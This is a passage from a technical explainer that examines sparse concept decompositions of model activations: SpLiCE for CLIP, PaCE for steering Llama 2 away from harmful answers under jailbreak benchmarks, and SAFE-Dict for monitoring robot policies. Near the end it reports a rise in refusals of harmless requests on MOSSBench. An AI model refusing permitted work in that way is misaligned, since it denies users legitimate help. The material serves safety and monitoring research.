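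Word embeddings still need a correction, because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the embedding space. Bhalla and colleagues measured this modality gap on MSCOCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, regardless of their content, but about zero between an image and a caption.

The gap limits how well any nonnegative sum of words can match an image. For unit vectors, the average cosine over many pairs is the squared length of their mean. The image mean and the text mean therefore each have a length of about 0.55, and they are roughly perpendicular. Suppose every embedding has a component of 0.55 along its own mean and none along the other. A nonnegative sum of words then has at least 30 per cent of its squared length along the text mean, because positive weights can't cancel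 the component the words share. The image has 30 per cent of its squared length along the image mean, where the words have no component. Even a perfect list of concepts can therefore reach a cosine of at most 0.7.

SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average MSCOCO image embedding from h and the average vocabulary embedding from every atom, and rescales the results to length 1. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a text embedding as

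text embedding of "dog" = μ_text + v_dog

where μ_text is the text mean and v_dog is an offset that images of dogs share. Subtracting each modality's mean leaves v_dog in both.

After centring, the average cosine was zero within and across modalities. Subtracting the means would produce this result even if the words' labels were shuffled, so the ablation is better evidence for centring. Without centring, SpLiCE did worse on classification accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions.

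The final step applies the lasso with nonnegative coefficients to the centred h and D. Setting λ₁ to around 0.2 or 0.3 left 5 to 20 concepts for most datasets. The recommended range of 10 to 30 concepts is based on how many people can easily understand, not on how many the picture contains. Bhalla and colleagues cite a finding that users understand explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts.

Such a large penalty shrinks the coefficients a lot. With λ₁ = 0.25, if only one word is selected and its dot product is 0.4, its coefficient is 0.15. SpLiCE rescales the reconstruction to length 1, adds the image mean back and rescales again. This corrects the length of the reconstruction but leaves the coefficients shrunken, so they are more useful for comparing words within an image than as absolute amounts.

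### Why the weights cannot be negative

It is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Even when a word has an antonym, as "day" has "night", a negative weight on one does not stand for the other, because CLIP does not place the two in opposite directions. Opposite directions would give a cosine near −1, but Bhalla and colleagues found an average of 0.72 across 71 antonym pairs before centring and 0.14 after it. A word and its negation with "not" also point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

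They also ran the decomposition with negative weights allowed. The reconstruction improved marginally, but the selected concepts matched the words of human captions less well, because concepts with negative weights were often absent from the image. Requiring nonnegative weights thus makes the list more readable but the fit slightly worse. It also limits the embeddings the dictionary can reproduce to a region that Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, call a concept cone.

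### Four conditions and a test of linearity

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which an image embedding is a sparse sum of text directions:

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
2. The embedding depends on these concepts and not on non-semantic details such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the amounts of the concepts.
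4. The encoders agree, so that an image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

In the proof, condition 2 removes the non-semantic details, and condition 3 makes the embedding a sum of one image direction per concept, weighted by the amounts. Condition 1 makes the sum sparse, and condition 4 replaces the image directions with text directions. The appendix version adds a fifth assumption, that a concept's text direction is the embedding of its word. This is doubtful for a word like "crane", whose single embedding represents both a bird and a machine.

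Even if all five assumptions hold, the result shows only that a correct sparse decomposition exists. Whether the lasso finds it depends on the overlaps between the atoms, as in the cherry example.

Bhalla and colleagues regard linearity as the most critical condition. They tested it with composite images, each made by placing one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. They then looked for the two weights that bring the weighted sum of the separate images' embeddings closest to the composite's embedding.

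| Inputs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine of fit with composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions, joined end to end | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to one half, as they would be if CLIP averaged its inputs. With a cosine of 0.76, the fit accounts for 58 per cent of the composite's squared length. Any two photographs would account for some of that, because image embeddings share a mean. If all the cosines between unrelated images were 0.3, the best fit from two of them would have a cosine of 0.37, with weights of 0.23. The measured cosine is well above this, so the test is evidence of additivity.

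It is weaker evidence for SpLiCE, which removes the shared mean before fitting. If the composite contains that mean to the same degree as other images, the cosine for the remainder, roughly calculated, is a little over 0.6, which corresponds to about 40 per cent of the squared length.

The test also combines separate scenes, so it doesn't show that "red" and "apple" add up when they describe the same object. A sum can't record which adjective goes with which noun, so a red cube beside a blue ball gets the same sum as a blue cube beside a red ball. The image test uses no word embeddings, so it provides no evidence about condition 4.

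### High accuracy, poor reconstruction

CLIP can classify images without training on the classes (zero-shot classification). It embeds the sentence "A photo of a …" for each class name and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the image embedding with SpLiCE's reconstruction of it from 20 to 35 concepts. Accuracy stayed at 0.96 on STL10 and fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397, from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007.

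With 512 concepts per image, SpLiCE fully recovered CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR100, MIT States and ImageNet. This is weak evidence that the concept labels are accurate, because any 512 independent directions with weights of either sign could reproduce a 512-dimensional embedding exactly.

SpLiCE's reconstructions are poor. They were often no closer to the original embedding, measured by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions, although the word dictionary did far better on classification. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this difference to a failure of condition 2, because CLIP also encodes non-semantic content that words don't capture and classification doesn't need.

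That is possible, but the accuracy results can't establish it. Zero-shot classification compares the reconstruction only with the class sentences, so a part of the residual that is perpendicular to all of them can't change the answer, whether it holds camera noise or a visual detail for which the dictionary has no word. The ImageNet results suggest that the residual contains meaning. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly, although this comparison favors the larger dictionary because the classifier uses the same names. Some of the loss therefore comes from words missing from the dictionary.

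### What the selected words refer to

Averaging the coefficients over many images can expose a bias in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled images, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. "Lilac flowers" was also a common concept for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the butterfly images in the validation set contained purple flowers. Confirming the coefficients by looking at the images, as was done in both cases, gives stronger evidence than any reconstruction score.

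Other words in the output are not literally true of the images. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues call this a perfect description, because the breed has poodle-like fur, but a monitor for poodles would raise a false alarm. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, although every image in the class showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. A missing dictionary atom could also cause it. We can't tell from the coefficients alone which explanation is right.

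A low coefficient doesn't prove that a concept is absent from the image either. Nouns dominate the decompositions, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because a noun can include the meaning of words that describe it, as "lemon" includes "yellow" and "fruit". The lasso favours such nouns, just as it replaced "red" and "apple" with "cherry", so an image of a lemon may get no weight on "yellow". The decomposition of a photograph of a sign included the sign's text, so a coefficient for "gasoline" might come from the written word when the image shows no fuel.

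In a user study with twenty ImageNet images, participants rated SpLiCE's explanations as significantly more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two other concept-based methods. These ratings measure whether the words fit the image, but a word can fit the image even if the embedding doesn't encode that concept.

### Editing the decomposition

If the coefficient for "glasses" holds the information about glasses, deleting it should impair a classifier for glasses but not other classifiers. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by setting the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They also trained linear probes on the SpLiCE coefficients and made the equivalent edit.

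| Accuracy on CelebA | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probe on SpLiCE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe on SpLiCE after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit was fairly selective. It is harder to tell how much information about glasses remains, because an accuracy of 0.69 could come from other concepts or from guessing the more common answer.

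A second edit removed an unwanted cue. The Waterbirds dataset pairs land birds mostly with land backgrounds, so a classifier learns to use the background. Deleting "forest", "bamboo" and related concepts raised the probe's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 0.48 to 0.60, while its accuracy on land birds on land fell by only 0.01.

These results show that the coefficients are useful for building an editable classifier, but are less informative about CLIP, because both classifiers received SpLiCE's output, which contains only the selected words. Testing whether CLIP's embedding stores information about glasses along the "glasses" atom would require removing that direction from the original embedding, including the residual, and classifying the result.

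### Whether images and words share directions

SpLiCE depends on the centred embedding of the word "dog" pointing in the same direction that the image encoder uses to represent dogs. If the two directions differ by 30 degrees, the "dog" atom can reproduce at most 75 per cent of the squared length of a pure dog embedding. The rest stays in the residual or is attributed to unrelated words whose embeddings happen to point in the missing direction.

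Studies with sparse autoencoders, which learn their atoms from the embeddings, give reasons to doubt this. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) presents evidence that a concept can activate different atoms for images and text, and argues that a shared dictionary then reconstructs both less well. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) traces the modality gap to many atoms specific to one modality. Removing those atoms closed the gap and preserved retrieval (matching images with captions), whereas shifting the embeddings left a large gap and made performance worse. SpLiCE's centring is also a shift, so it may align the averages of the image and text embeddings but leave much of the difference between them.

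The same experiment offers SpLiCE some support, because the atoms common to both modalities were enough for retrieval. The separation may also be partly an artefact of the autoencoders. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoders learn mostly separate atoms for images and text, while a version based on matching pursuit learned more atoms that respond to both. These results make it likely that only some words have a usable image direction, and SpLiCE does not check which ones do.

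One remedy is to build the atoms from images. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) does this and uses text only to generate provisional labels or to interpret the result. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) averages the image embeddings of each class and arranges the atoms in a hierarchy. The drawback is that every concept again needs example images, which SpLiCE had made unnecessary.

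### Tests by later researchers

The most direct comparisons with SpLiCE come from researchers who propose rival methods. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) learn perpendicular concept directions from images and name them afterwards. On ImageNet, their reconstructions had substantially higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's did at comparable numbers of concepts. This is unsurprising, because the directions were fitted to the same kind of images, and it doesn't make the names more accurate. For one concept, whose images they describe as showing screws, the automatic descriptions included drumsticks and bassoon reeds.

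They also prove a lower bound on the error of any fixed dictionary. Let δ measure how far the true concept directions are from any weighted sum of the dictionary's atoms. The total reconstruction error is at least δ times a number that depends on how much the concepts vary across images. But these sums can use any number of atoms, with weights of either sign, so for an overcomplete vocabulary like SpLiCE's, δ will normally be zero, and so will the bound. SpLiCE's error must then come from the limits on the number and sign of its weights, together with the shrinkage.

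Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, found much larger losses in accuracy than Bhalla and colleagues had reported on the smaller benchmarks. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 61.9 per cent and SpLiCE 42.9. On Flickr30k, the original embeddings ranked a correct caption first for 67.2 per cent of images, compared with 36.4 per cent for SpLiCE's. Their own method, GRACE, scored 48.0 per cent on ImageNet and 48.5 on Flickr30k. GRACE had the advantage of training on ImageNet with a vocabulary from ImageNet captions, whereas SpLiCE used its general vocabulary. GRACE also applies a learned rotation to its concept atoms, which can correct differences in direction that subtracting a mean cannot.

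The losses fit the earlier pattern. A few common words are enough to tell broad categories apart, but not to identify a species or the caption that matches a particular photograph.

Peirone and colleagues also compared the coefficients with human judgements of how similar two videos are, using a newer model than CLIP. Similarity scores computed from SpLiCE's coefficients had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, against 0.52 for the original embeddings and 0.56 for GRACE. For the main objects in the videos, SpLiCE's coefficients had the highest correlation of the three, at 0.62. By this measure, the coefficients keep most of the information that matters to people when they judge similarity, even though the reconstructions lose a good deal.

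Peirone and colleagues trained classifiers on the coefficients to recognise the general activity in a video, such as cooking or sports. The classifiers trained on SpLiCE's coefficients were more accurate than those trained on GRACE's (a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5), but they used an average of 633 concepts instead of about 28. Even when each video has a short list of words, one broad concept can be spread over hundreds of words across a dataset.

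In another example, they deleted one concept from a video's description and rescaled the rest. The similarity between two related videos dropped sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They attribute the drop to SpLiCE putting most of the weight on a few concepts. The lasso typically does this when atoms overlap, and an elastic net would reduce the effect.

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to CLIP's text embeddings. It compares the coefficients before and after prompt learning, in which an algorithm represents the wording around a class name as a set of numbers and optimises them. Using text embeddings avoids the modality problem, because the dictionary's atoms also come from the text encoder. The study includes no intervention, so it does not show whether the concepts that change are the ones that alter the classifier's decisions.

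## Forty thousand word concepts in a language model: PaCE

SpLiCE could take the atom for "dog" straight from CLIP's text encoder. Most language models have no encoder that turns a word into a direction at a given layer, so researchers have to extract each direction from the model's activations on example text. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this for 40,000 words in *PaCE* (Parsimonious Concept Engineering). Unlike SpLiCE, PaCE uses the coefficients to delete unwanted concepts from the activation while the model is running, so that a harmful request gets a harmless answer. It was tested on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

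A wrong coefficient in SpLiCE misleads a reader, but in PaCE it changes what the model writes. The model's answers therefore provide some indirect evidence about PaCE's coefficients.

### From scenarios to atoms

The 40,000 words are the most frequent ones in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. For each word, GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios, with facts from Wikipedia in its prompt to make them more varied. One scenario for "lazy" is skipping the gym to take a nap. The resulting dataset, PaCE-1M, has more than 1.2 million sentences. Luo and colleagues then computed one atom per word and layer:

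1. Insert each scenario into a template that names the word ("Consider the … in the following scenario") and ends with "Answer:".
2. Run the model on this prompt and record the activation of the last token at the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activation from a scenario for some other word, and rescale the difference to length 1. Repeat this for many pairs.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and take the first principal direction as the atom.

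The subtraction cancels what all the prompts share, such as the template's fixed wording, but not the concept word itself, which appears only in the prompts for that concept. The atom for "poison" may therefore partly represent the mention of the word, and respond less to a request that describes poisoning without using it.

The scenarios also affect an atom's direction. The published examples for "harm" are mostly accidents and neglect, such as forgetting to water a friend's plants, missing a deadline or overlooking a software bug. An atom built from these may not match the direction in which the model represents deliberate harm.

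The PCA step raises two further problems. PCA usually starts by subtracting the mean of the vectors, but here the mean difference is the shift that the concept causes. Without the subtraction, the first principal direction lies close to the mean if the mean is large compared with the variation around it. Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they subtracted the mean. PCA also leaves the sign open, because if v is a principal direction then so is −v. The sign does not affect deletion, which sets the coefficient to zero either way. But the threshold for an alarm on "murder" could be 0.6 or −0.6 depending on the sign, and a nonnegativity constraint would rule out any atom that pointed away from its concept.

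The atoms overlap heavily. The ten atoms closest to "love", including "affection" and "sympathy", have similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Even a coherence of 0.6 reduces the coherence bound to one active atom. Luo and colleagues don't describe pruning near-synonyms, and their lists include both "supper" and "Supper".

The experiments used only the 10,000 most frequent words, with a separate dictionary for each of 19 layers. An activation in the 13B model has 5,120 dimensions, so each dictionary has about twice as many atoms as the activation has dimensions.

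### Deleting "red" from a red apple

PaCE decomposes the activation with the elastic net, using the active-set solver of You and colleagues. In the notation used here, the penalties are λ₁ = 0.0475 and λ₂ = 0.0025, and coefficients may be negative. Because λ₂ is so small, the general stability bound is weak and allows the coefficient vector to move up to ten times as far as the activation.

GPT-4 rates every concept for the task at hand. For making answers less toxic, "harmful" is undesirable, while "bird" and "laptop" are benign. PaCE sets the coefficients of the 50 highest-rated undesirable concepts to zero, leaves the others as they are, and adds the residual back. The new activation is

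h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the 50 deleted concepts only. Luo and colleagues keep the residual because it may hold information the dictionary doesn't capture, such as grammar. Poor reconstruction therefore does much less damage than in SpLiCE. If all 50 coefficients are zero, the activation passes through unchanged, however badly the atoms fit it. The drawback is that any part of an undesirable concept that ends up in the residual also survives.

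Luo and colleagues illustrate the deletion by removing "red" from an activation that means "red apple". Let "red" be (1, 0) and let "apple" overlap with it this time, at (0.6, 0.8), so that h = red + apple = (1.6, 0.8). Orthogonal projection, an older method, removes everything that lies along "red". This leaves (0, 0.8), which is apple − 0.6 red, because 0.6 of the 1.6 units removed came from "apple". PaCE's method, oblique projection, first splits h into one unit of each concept and then subtracts only the unit of "red", which leaves exactly "apple", (0.6, 0.8).

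This works if the regression finds the right decomposition. In the earlier two-neuron example, the regression described a red apple as 1.25 cherry + 0.25 apple. Deleting "red" would change nothing, since its coefficient is zero. Deleting "cherry" would remove all of the red and three quarters of the apple, even though no cherry is present.

### Is adding a fixed vector a special case?

Another older method, vector addition, subtracts the same multiple of a concept direction from every activation. In the red apple example, it gives the right result only if that multiple matches the amount of red. Luo and colleagues claim that orthogonal projection and vector addition are both special cases of oblique projection. This is correct for orthogonal projection, which is oblique projection with only the undesirable atoms in the dictionary and the penalties set to zero.

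For vector addition they use a dictionary with a single atom v and a squared penalty, which means minimising ‖h − zv‖² + λz² over z. By the earlier one-atom formula, with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = λ, the solution is

z = (h · v)/(1 + λ)

and this depends on h. With λ = 1, an activation whose dot product with v is 4 loses 2 units of v, one with a dot product of 1 loses half a unit, and one perpendicular to v loses nothing. Vector addition would subtract the same amount from all three. Luo and colleagues' proof shows that some λ gives any desired strength for a given activation, but a different activation generally needs a different λ. If the desired strength exceeds the dot product, λ must even be negative, which turns the penalty into a reward for large coefficients. With λ fixed, the formula is really a partial orthogonal projection that removes a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the component along v.

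In practice PaCE resembles vector addition for a different reason. It decomposes the activation once per prompt, when the model is about to produce the first token of its answer, and then reuses the same coefficients. From the second token on, it therefore subtracts a fixed vector at each layer. The vector is tailored to the prompt, but its coefficients describe only the state at the start of the answer. A monitor that worked this way would miss a concept that first appeared partway through the answer.

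### Safety scores

The main test used SafeEdit, a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with an automatic scorer that rates the safety of each answer. Luo and colleagues compared PaCE with three other methods: prompting the model to avoid the listed undesirable concepts, removing the single concept "harmful" by vector addition, and removing it by orthogonal projection. The table gives the scores they reported, in per cent, and the last row gives means computed from those scores.

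| Category | 7B, original | 7B, prompting | 7B, vector addition | 7B, orthogonal projection | 7B, PaCE | 13B, best other method | 13B, PaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | 17.6 | 82.5 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 93.7 |
| Pornography | 19.5 | 47.3 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| Ethics and morality | 10.1 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 70.0 | 97.7 |
| Illegal activities | 7.8 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 94.9 |
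| Mental harm | 11.3 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 98.9 |
| Offensiveness | 17.2 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Physical harm | 22.6 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 99.3 |
| Privacy and property | 11.8 | 72.4 | 61.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 90.8 |
| Unfairness and bias | 17.2 | 56.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 98.9 |
| Mean | 15.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 96.5 |

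PaCE scored highest in every category on the 13B model and in six of nine on the 7B model. In the other three, prompting scored much higher than PaCE on political sensitivity, vector addition scored slightly higher on ethics and morality, and PaCE had the lowest score of the four methods on pornography.

The original scores are low because Luo and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original answer had scored below 50 per cent. Merely changing the answers would probably raise the average, and so would making them incoherent, since nonsense contains no instructions. Vector addition reached a mean of 59.2 on the 7B model, but the published samples of its answers are repetitive nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from 3.51 to 7.58. PaCE left perplexity almost unchanged, at 3.52.

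PaCE's lead also depends on the kind of attack. On AdvBench, where attacks use an optimised string of characters to make the model comply with a harmful request, PaCE scored 96.7 on the 7B model and vector addition scored 94.5. Luo and colleagues suggest that role-play attacks like those in SafeEdit mix more concepts, which makes a decomposition more useful.

In another experiment, PaCE deleted 50 concepts related to made-up facts when the models were asked for biographies. On one set of people, the 13B model's factual accuracy rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent. The 7B model's rose from 18.4 to 27.7 per cent, slightly less than with prompting. PaCE computed its coefficients before the model wrote any facts, so they could not have detected particular false claims. The deletion more likely made the model more cautious in general.

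### What the scores say about the coefficients

Luo and colleagues built the 7B system up step by step, which shows where the improvement comes from:

| Dictionary | Concepts deleted | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Six emotions | "disgust" | 50.2 |
| 10,000 words | "harmful" | 57.6 |
| 10,000 words | A cluster of 27 words such as "murder" and "brutal" | 62.3 |
| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 10 | 65.1 |
| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 50 | 76.5 |

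The final score is higher than the full system's mean of 72.0, which it should match, and the paper doesn't explain why. Comparisons between the two tables are therefore rough, but two are still informative. Deleting "disgust" with a dictionary of only six emotions raises the score from about 15 to 50, more than half of the total improvement. And when PaCE deletes only "harmful", it scores 57.6, no better than vector addition (59.2) or orthogonal projection (58.9) with the same concept. So the advantage over these methods seems to come from deleting many concepts at once. The decomposition may make this possible, because subtracting the full projections on 50 overlapping atoms would remove their shared parts repeatedly.

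Sparsity made only a small difference to PaCE's safety score. The score was 68.9 with only the squared penalty, which sets no coefficient to zero, and 66.5 with only the absolute-value penalty (the lasso). Mixtures with 35, 65 and 95 per cent weight on the absolute-value penalty scored 65.4, 71.6 and 72.0. Since a dense decomposition scored almost as well as the best sparse one, a good safety score does not show that the regression selected the right concepts.

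The solver comparison supports the same conclusion. Orthogonal matching pursuit scored 63.1 with 50 atoms and 70.8 with 200. Either these activations contain far more than 50 concepts, or deletion works better when the decomposition is less selective. Luo and colleagues do not report how many atoms the elastic net used.

Harmless questions provide better evidence, because on them PaCE ought to do nothing. Luo and colleagues ran it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. If the 50 coefficients had all been zero, the model would have given its original answers. On the 7B model, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 37.1 per cent. Barring random variation, this means that undesirable atoms had nonzero coefficients on at least 6 per cent of the questions. A few of these may be legitimate, since questions about law or medicine can involve harm, but most are probably false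 alarms. On the 13B model accuracy fell only from 54.9 to 54.1. (The competing methods lost more on both models.)

The results thus give some evidence that the 50 undesirable atoms, as a group, meet the last of the seven conditions, use by the network. They give little evidence about single labels. If the regression confuses "murder" with "kill" and both are on the list, PaCE removes both, and the error doesn't show in the results. Errors among the 9,950 other atoms matter only when they change the coefficients of atoms on the list. Deleting 50 random atoms with equally large coefficients would show how much the labels contribute, but Luo and colleagues report no such control.

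PaCE calls the coefficients "an accurate interpretation" of the input. Testing that would require checking, on text with known concepts, whether each coefficient is high when its concept is present and low when it is absent. AxBench, a later benchmark, does this for other methods.

### The cost of a decomposition

One elastic-net decomposition took 0.411 seconds, but the 7B model with PaCE needed only 0.119 seconds per token because PaCE reuses the decomposition's weights across tokens. The average response took 44.8 seconds, or about 376 tokens at that speed, so a single decomposition adds about 0.001 seconds per token. It is unclear whether the 0.411 seconds covers all 19 layers or just one. If it covers just one, the decompositions take 7.8 seconds per response, or about 0.02 seconds per token.

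Even that is only about a quarter of the 0.078 seconds per token that PaCE adds to the original model's 0.041. The rest must come from other steps. Some of these seem to depend on the size of the dictionary, since the time per response on the 13B model rose from 21 to 50 seconds as the dictionary grew to 10,000 words.

Matching pursuit with 50 atoms takes 0.045 seconds but scores 9 points lower on safety than the elastic net. With 200 atoms, it takes 0.749 seconds, which is longer than the elastic net, and still scores slightly lower on safety.

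These times matter more for monitoring than for PaCE itself. A monitor that computed new coefficients for every token would take at least 0.411 seconds per token, ten times as long as the model takes to produce one.

### A successor with a new dictionary

Jinqi Luo and René Vidal, two of PaCE's authors, later applied the same projection to models that also accept images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, kept the elastic net and both its settings but did not reuse PaCE-1M, because its purely synthetic text says nothing about images. (A monitor for robot policies also follows a recipe similar to PaCE's.)

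The new dictionary has 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database. Each concept has 50 captioned images that match it and 50 that do not. Its atom is the mean activation on the matching set minus the mean on the non-matching set. This avoids PCA and gives the atom a definite sign, so a positive coefficient indicates that the concept is present.

Oblique projection again made the models safer and somewhat less capable. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than Llama 2, the safety score on one set of attacks rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while accuracy on MMMU, an exam with images, fell from 0.546 to 0.496. MMMU accuracy also fell by 0.020 and 0.068 for the two other models tested. The false alarms inferred from the MMLU results are therefore probably not limited to Llama 2 or to GPT-4's scenarios.

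Luo, Yang and colleagues prefer a sparse autoencoder for computing the coefficients. It took 0.0017 seconds per token, compared with 0.0772 for the elastic net, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was safer (0.84) and more accurate (0.521) when using it.

### "Killing time"

"Kill" is harmful in some sentences and harmless in others, but GPT-4 classifies each word only once per task. If "kill" is on the list of concepts to remove, PaCE will remove any "kill" component it finds, even from a question about killing time. Luo and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that this does no harm because the regression won't choose "kill" for that question. The dictionary also contains words with clearer meanings, such as "murder" and "spend". If the model represents the question's meaning correctly, they argue, its activation lies closer to "spend" and "time" than to "kill", so a sparse decomposition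 will pick those two.

Even if the model has understood the sentence, the argument needs several of the numbered conditions, above all coverage. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with "pass" (as in passing the time) at (1, 0, 0), "time" at (0, 1, 0) and "murder" at (0, 0, 1). GPT-4's scenarios for "kill" mix both senses, so its atom is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). A sentence about killing time has the activation (1, 1, 0). The lasso with λ₁ = 0.1 then gives:

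| Dictionary | "pass" | "time" | "kill" | "murder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four atoms | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Without "pass" | – | 0.05 | 1.41 | −0.65 |

With all four atoms in the dictionary, the argument is nearly right. "Kill" receives a little weight because it overlaps with both active atoms, as "cherry" did with "red" and "apple". Without "pass", "kill" is the only atom that can supply the missing part of the activation, and a negative weight on "murder" cancels the violent part of "kill". Deleting "kill" would then remove 85 per cent of the harmless meaning and leave a large negative amount of violence that the sentence never contained.

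Luo and colleagues rely on "spend" to stand in for "pass". But their clustering of the 13B model's atoms groups "spend" with "cost", "budget" and "payment", so its direction seems to represent spending money. Another of the 10,000 words may still cover the right sense. The clustering also gives their argument some support, because it groups "kill" with "murder", "evil" and "brutal". If the "kill" atom represents only the violent sense, it has little overlap with a harmless sentence and will get little weight, even if the dictionary lacks other concepts the sentence needs.

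The closest thing to an experiment comes from PaCE's successor, in which Luo, Yang and colleagues tested oblique projection on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that safety measures tend to reject by mistake. The average refusal rate rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. Nearly all of the increase came from the category of requests with a counterintuitive interpretation, where the rate rose from 0.11 to 0.19. One would expect this if some harmless requests received weight on undesirable atoms, though refusal rates alone can't show which atoms were responsible.

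## Monitoring a robot policy for hazardous concepts: SAFE-Dict

PaCE computes its coefficients once, before the answer begins. A robot needs more frequent readings, because a safe task can turn dangerous when the scene changes. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFE-Dict, a monitor that decomposes the activation of a robot's model each time the model processes an image and an instruction. SAFE-Dict adds the coefficients of hazardous concepts into one score and weakens those concepts if the score is too high.

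SAFE-Dict monitors vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer" and output movements. In a VLA model, two encoders turn the image and the text into vectors, a decoder combines them, and an action head converts the decoder's last activation, h, into an action. SAFE-Dict reads h just before it reaches the action head. It also works on vision-language models that write a plan for other software to carry out, and most of the tests use these planning models.

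*Act on What You See* reports that pretrained VLA models internally distinguish pedestrians from objects and encode signals of future collisions, but that imitation training fails to turn these signals into appropriate actions. A monitor could use the signals, though a concept readable in h does not necessarily affect what the robot does.

### From robot tasks to an alarm

SAFE-Dict builds its dictionary once, in four steps:

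1. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, looks at images and instructions from the robot's training data and lists up to ten objects, materials or states that matter for each task. The default dictionary has 128 concepts.
2. Qwen-3, a language model, writes sentences in the style of robot instructions, called stimuli, each containing the concept's exact name. The default is 40 per concept.
3. Qwen-3 also gives each concept a harm weight between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes reference values, such as 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.30 for a fork and 0.85 for a bleach bottle.
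4. The robot's model processes each sentence together with an image. The first principal component of the resulting activations becomes the concept's atom.

While the robot works, SAFE-Dict computes the elastic-net coefficients of h, which may be negative, and then the score

s = Σᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ|

where wᵢ is the harm weight and the sum runs over the concepts on a list of harmful ones. If s exceeds 0.85, SAFE-Dict takes the eight concepts with the largest wᵢ|zᵢ| and reduces their coefficients by 60 per cent. It then rebuilds the activation and adds the residual back, so the action head receives

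h − 0.6 Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

with the sum over those eight concepts. PaCE makes the same kind of edit, but removes the whole coefficient and does so for every prompt.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and taking the absolute value keeps it from affecting the score. However, an activation pointing away from "gasoline" then counts as much as one pointing towards it. In the "killing time" example from the previous section, the coefficient of −0.65 on "murder" would count as evidence of murder.

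Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the dictionary atoms for "gasoline", "lit stove" and "bowl" lie along the first three, in that order. The fourth neuron tracks the position of the robot's arm and has no atom. The instruction is to put a gasoline can on a lit stove, and the layer's activation vector is h = (1, 0.8, 0, 0.3).

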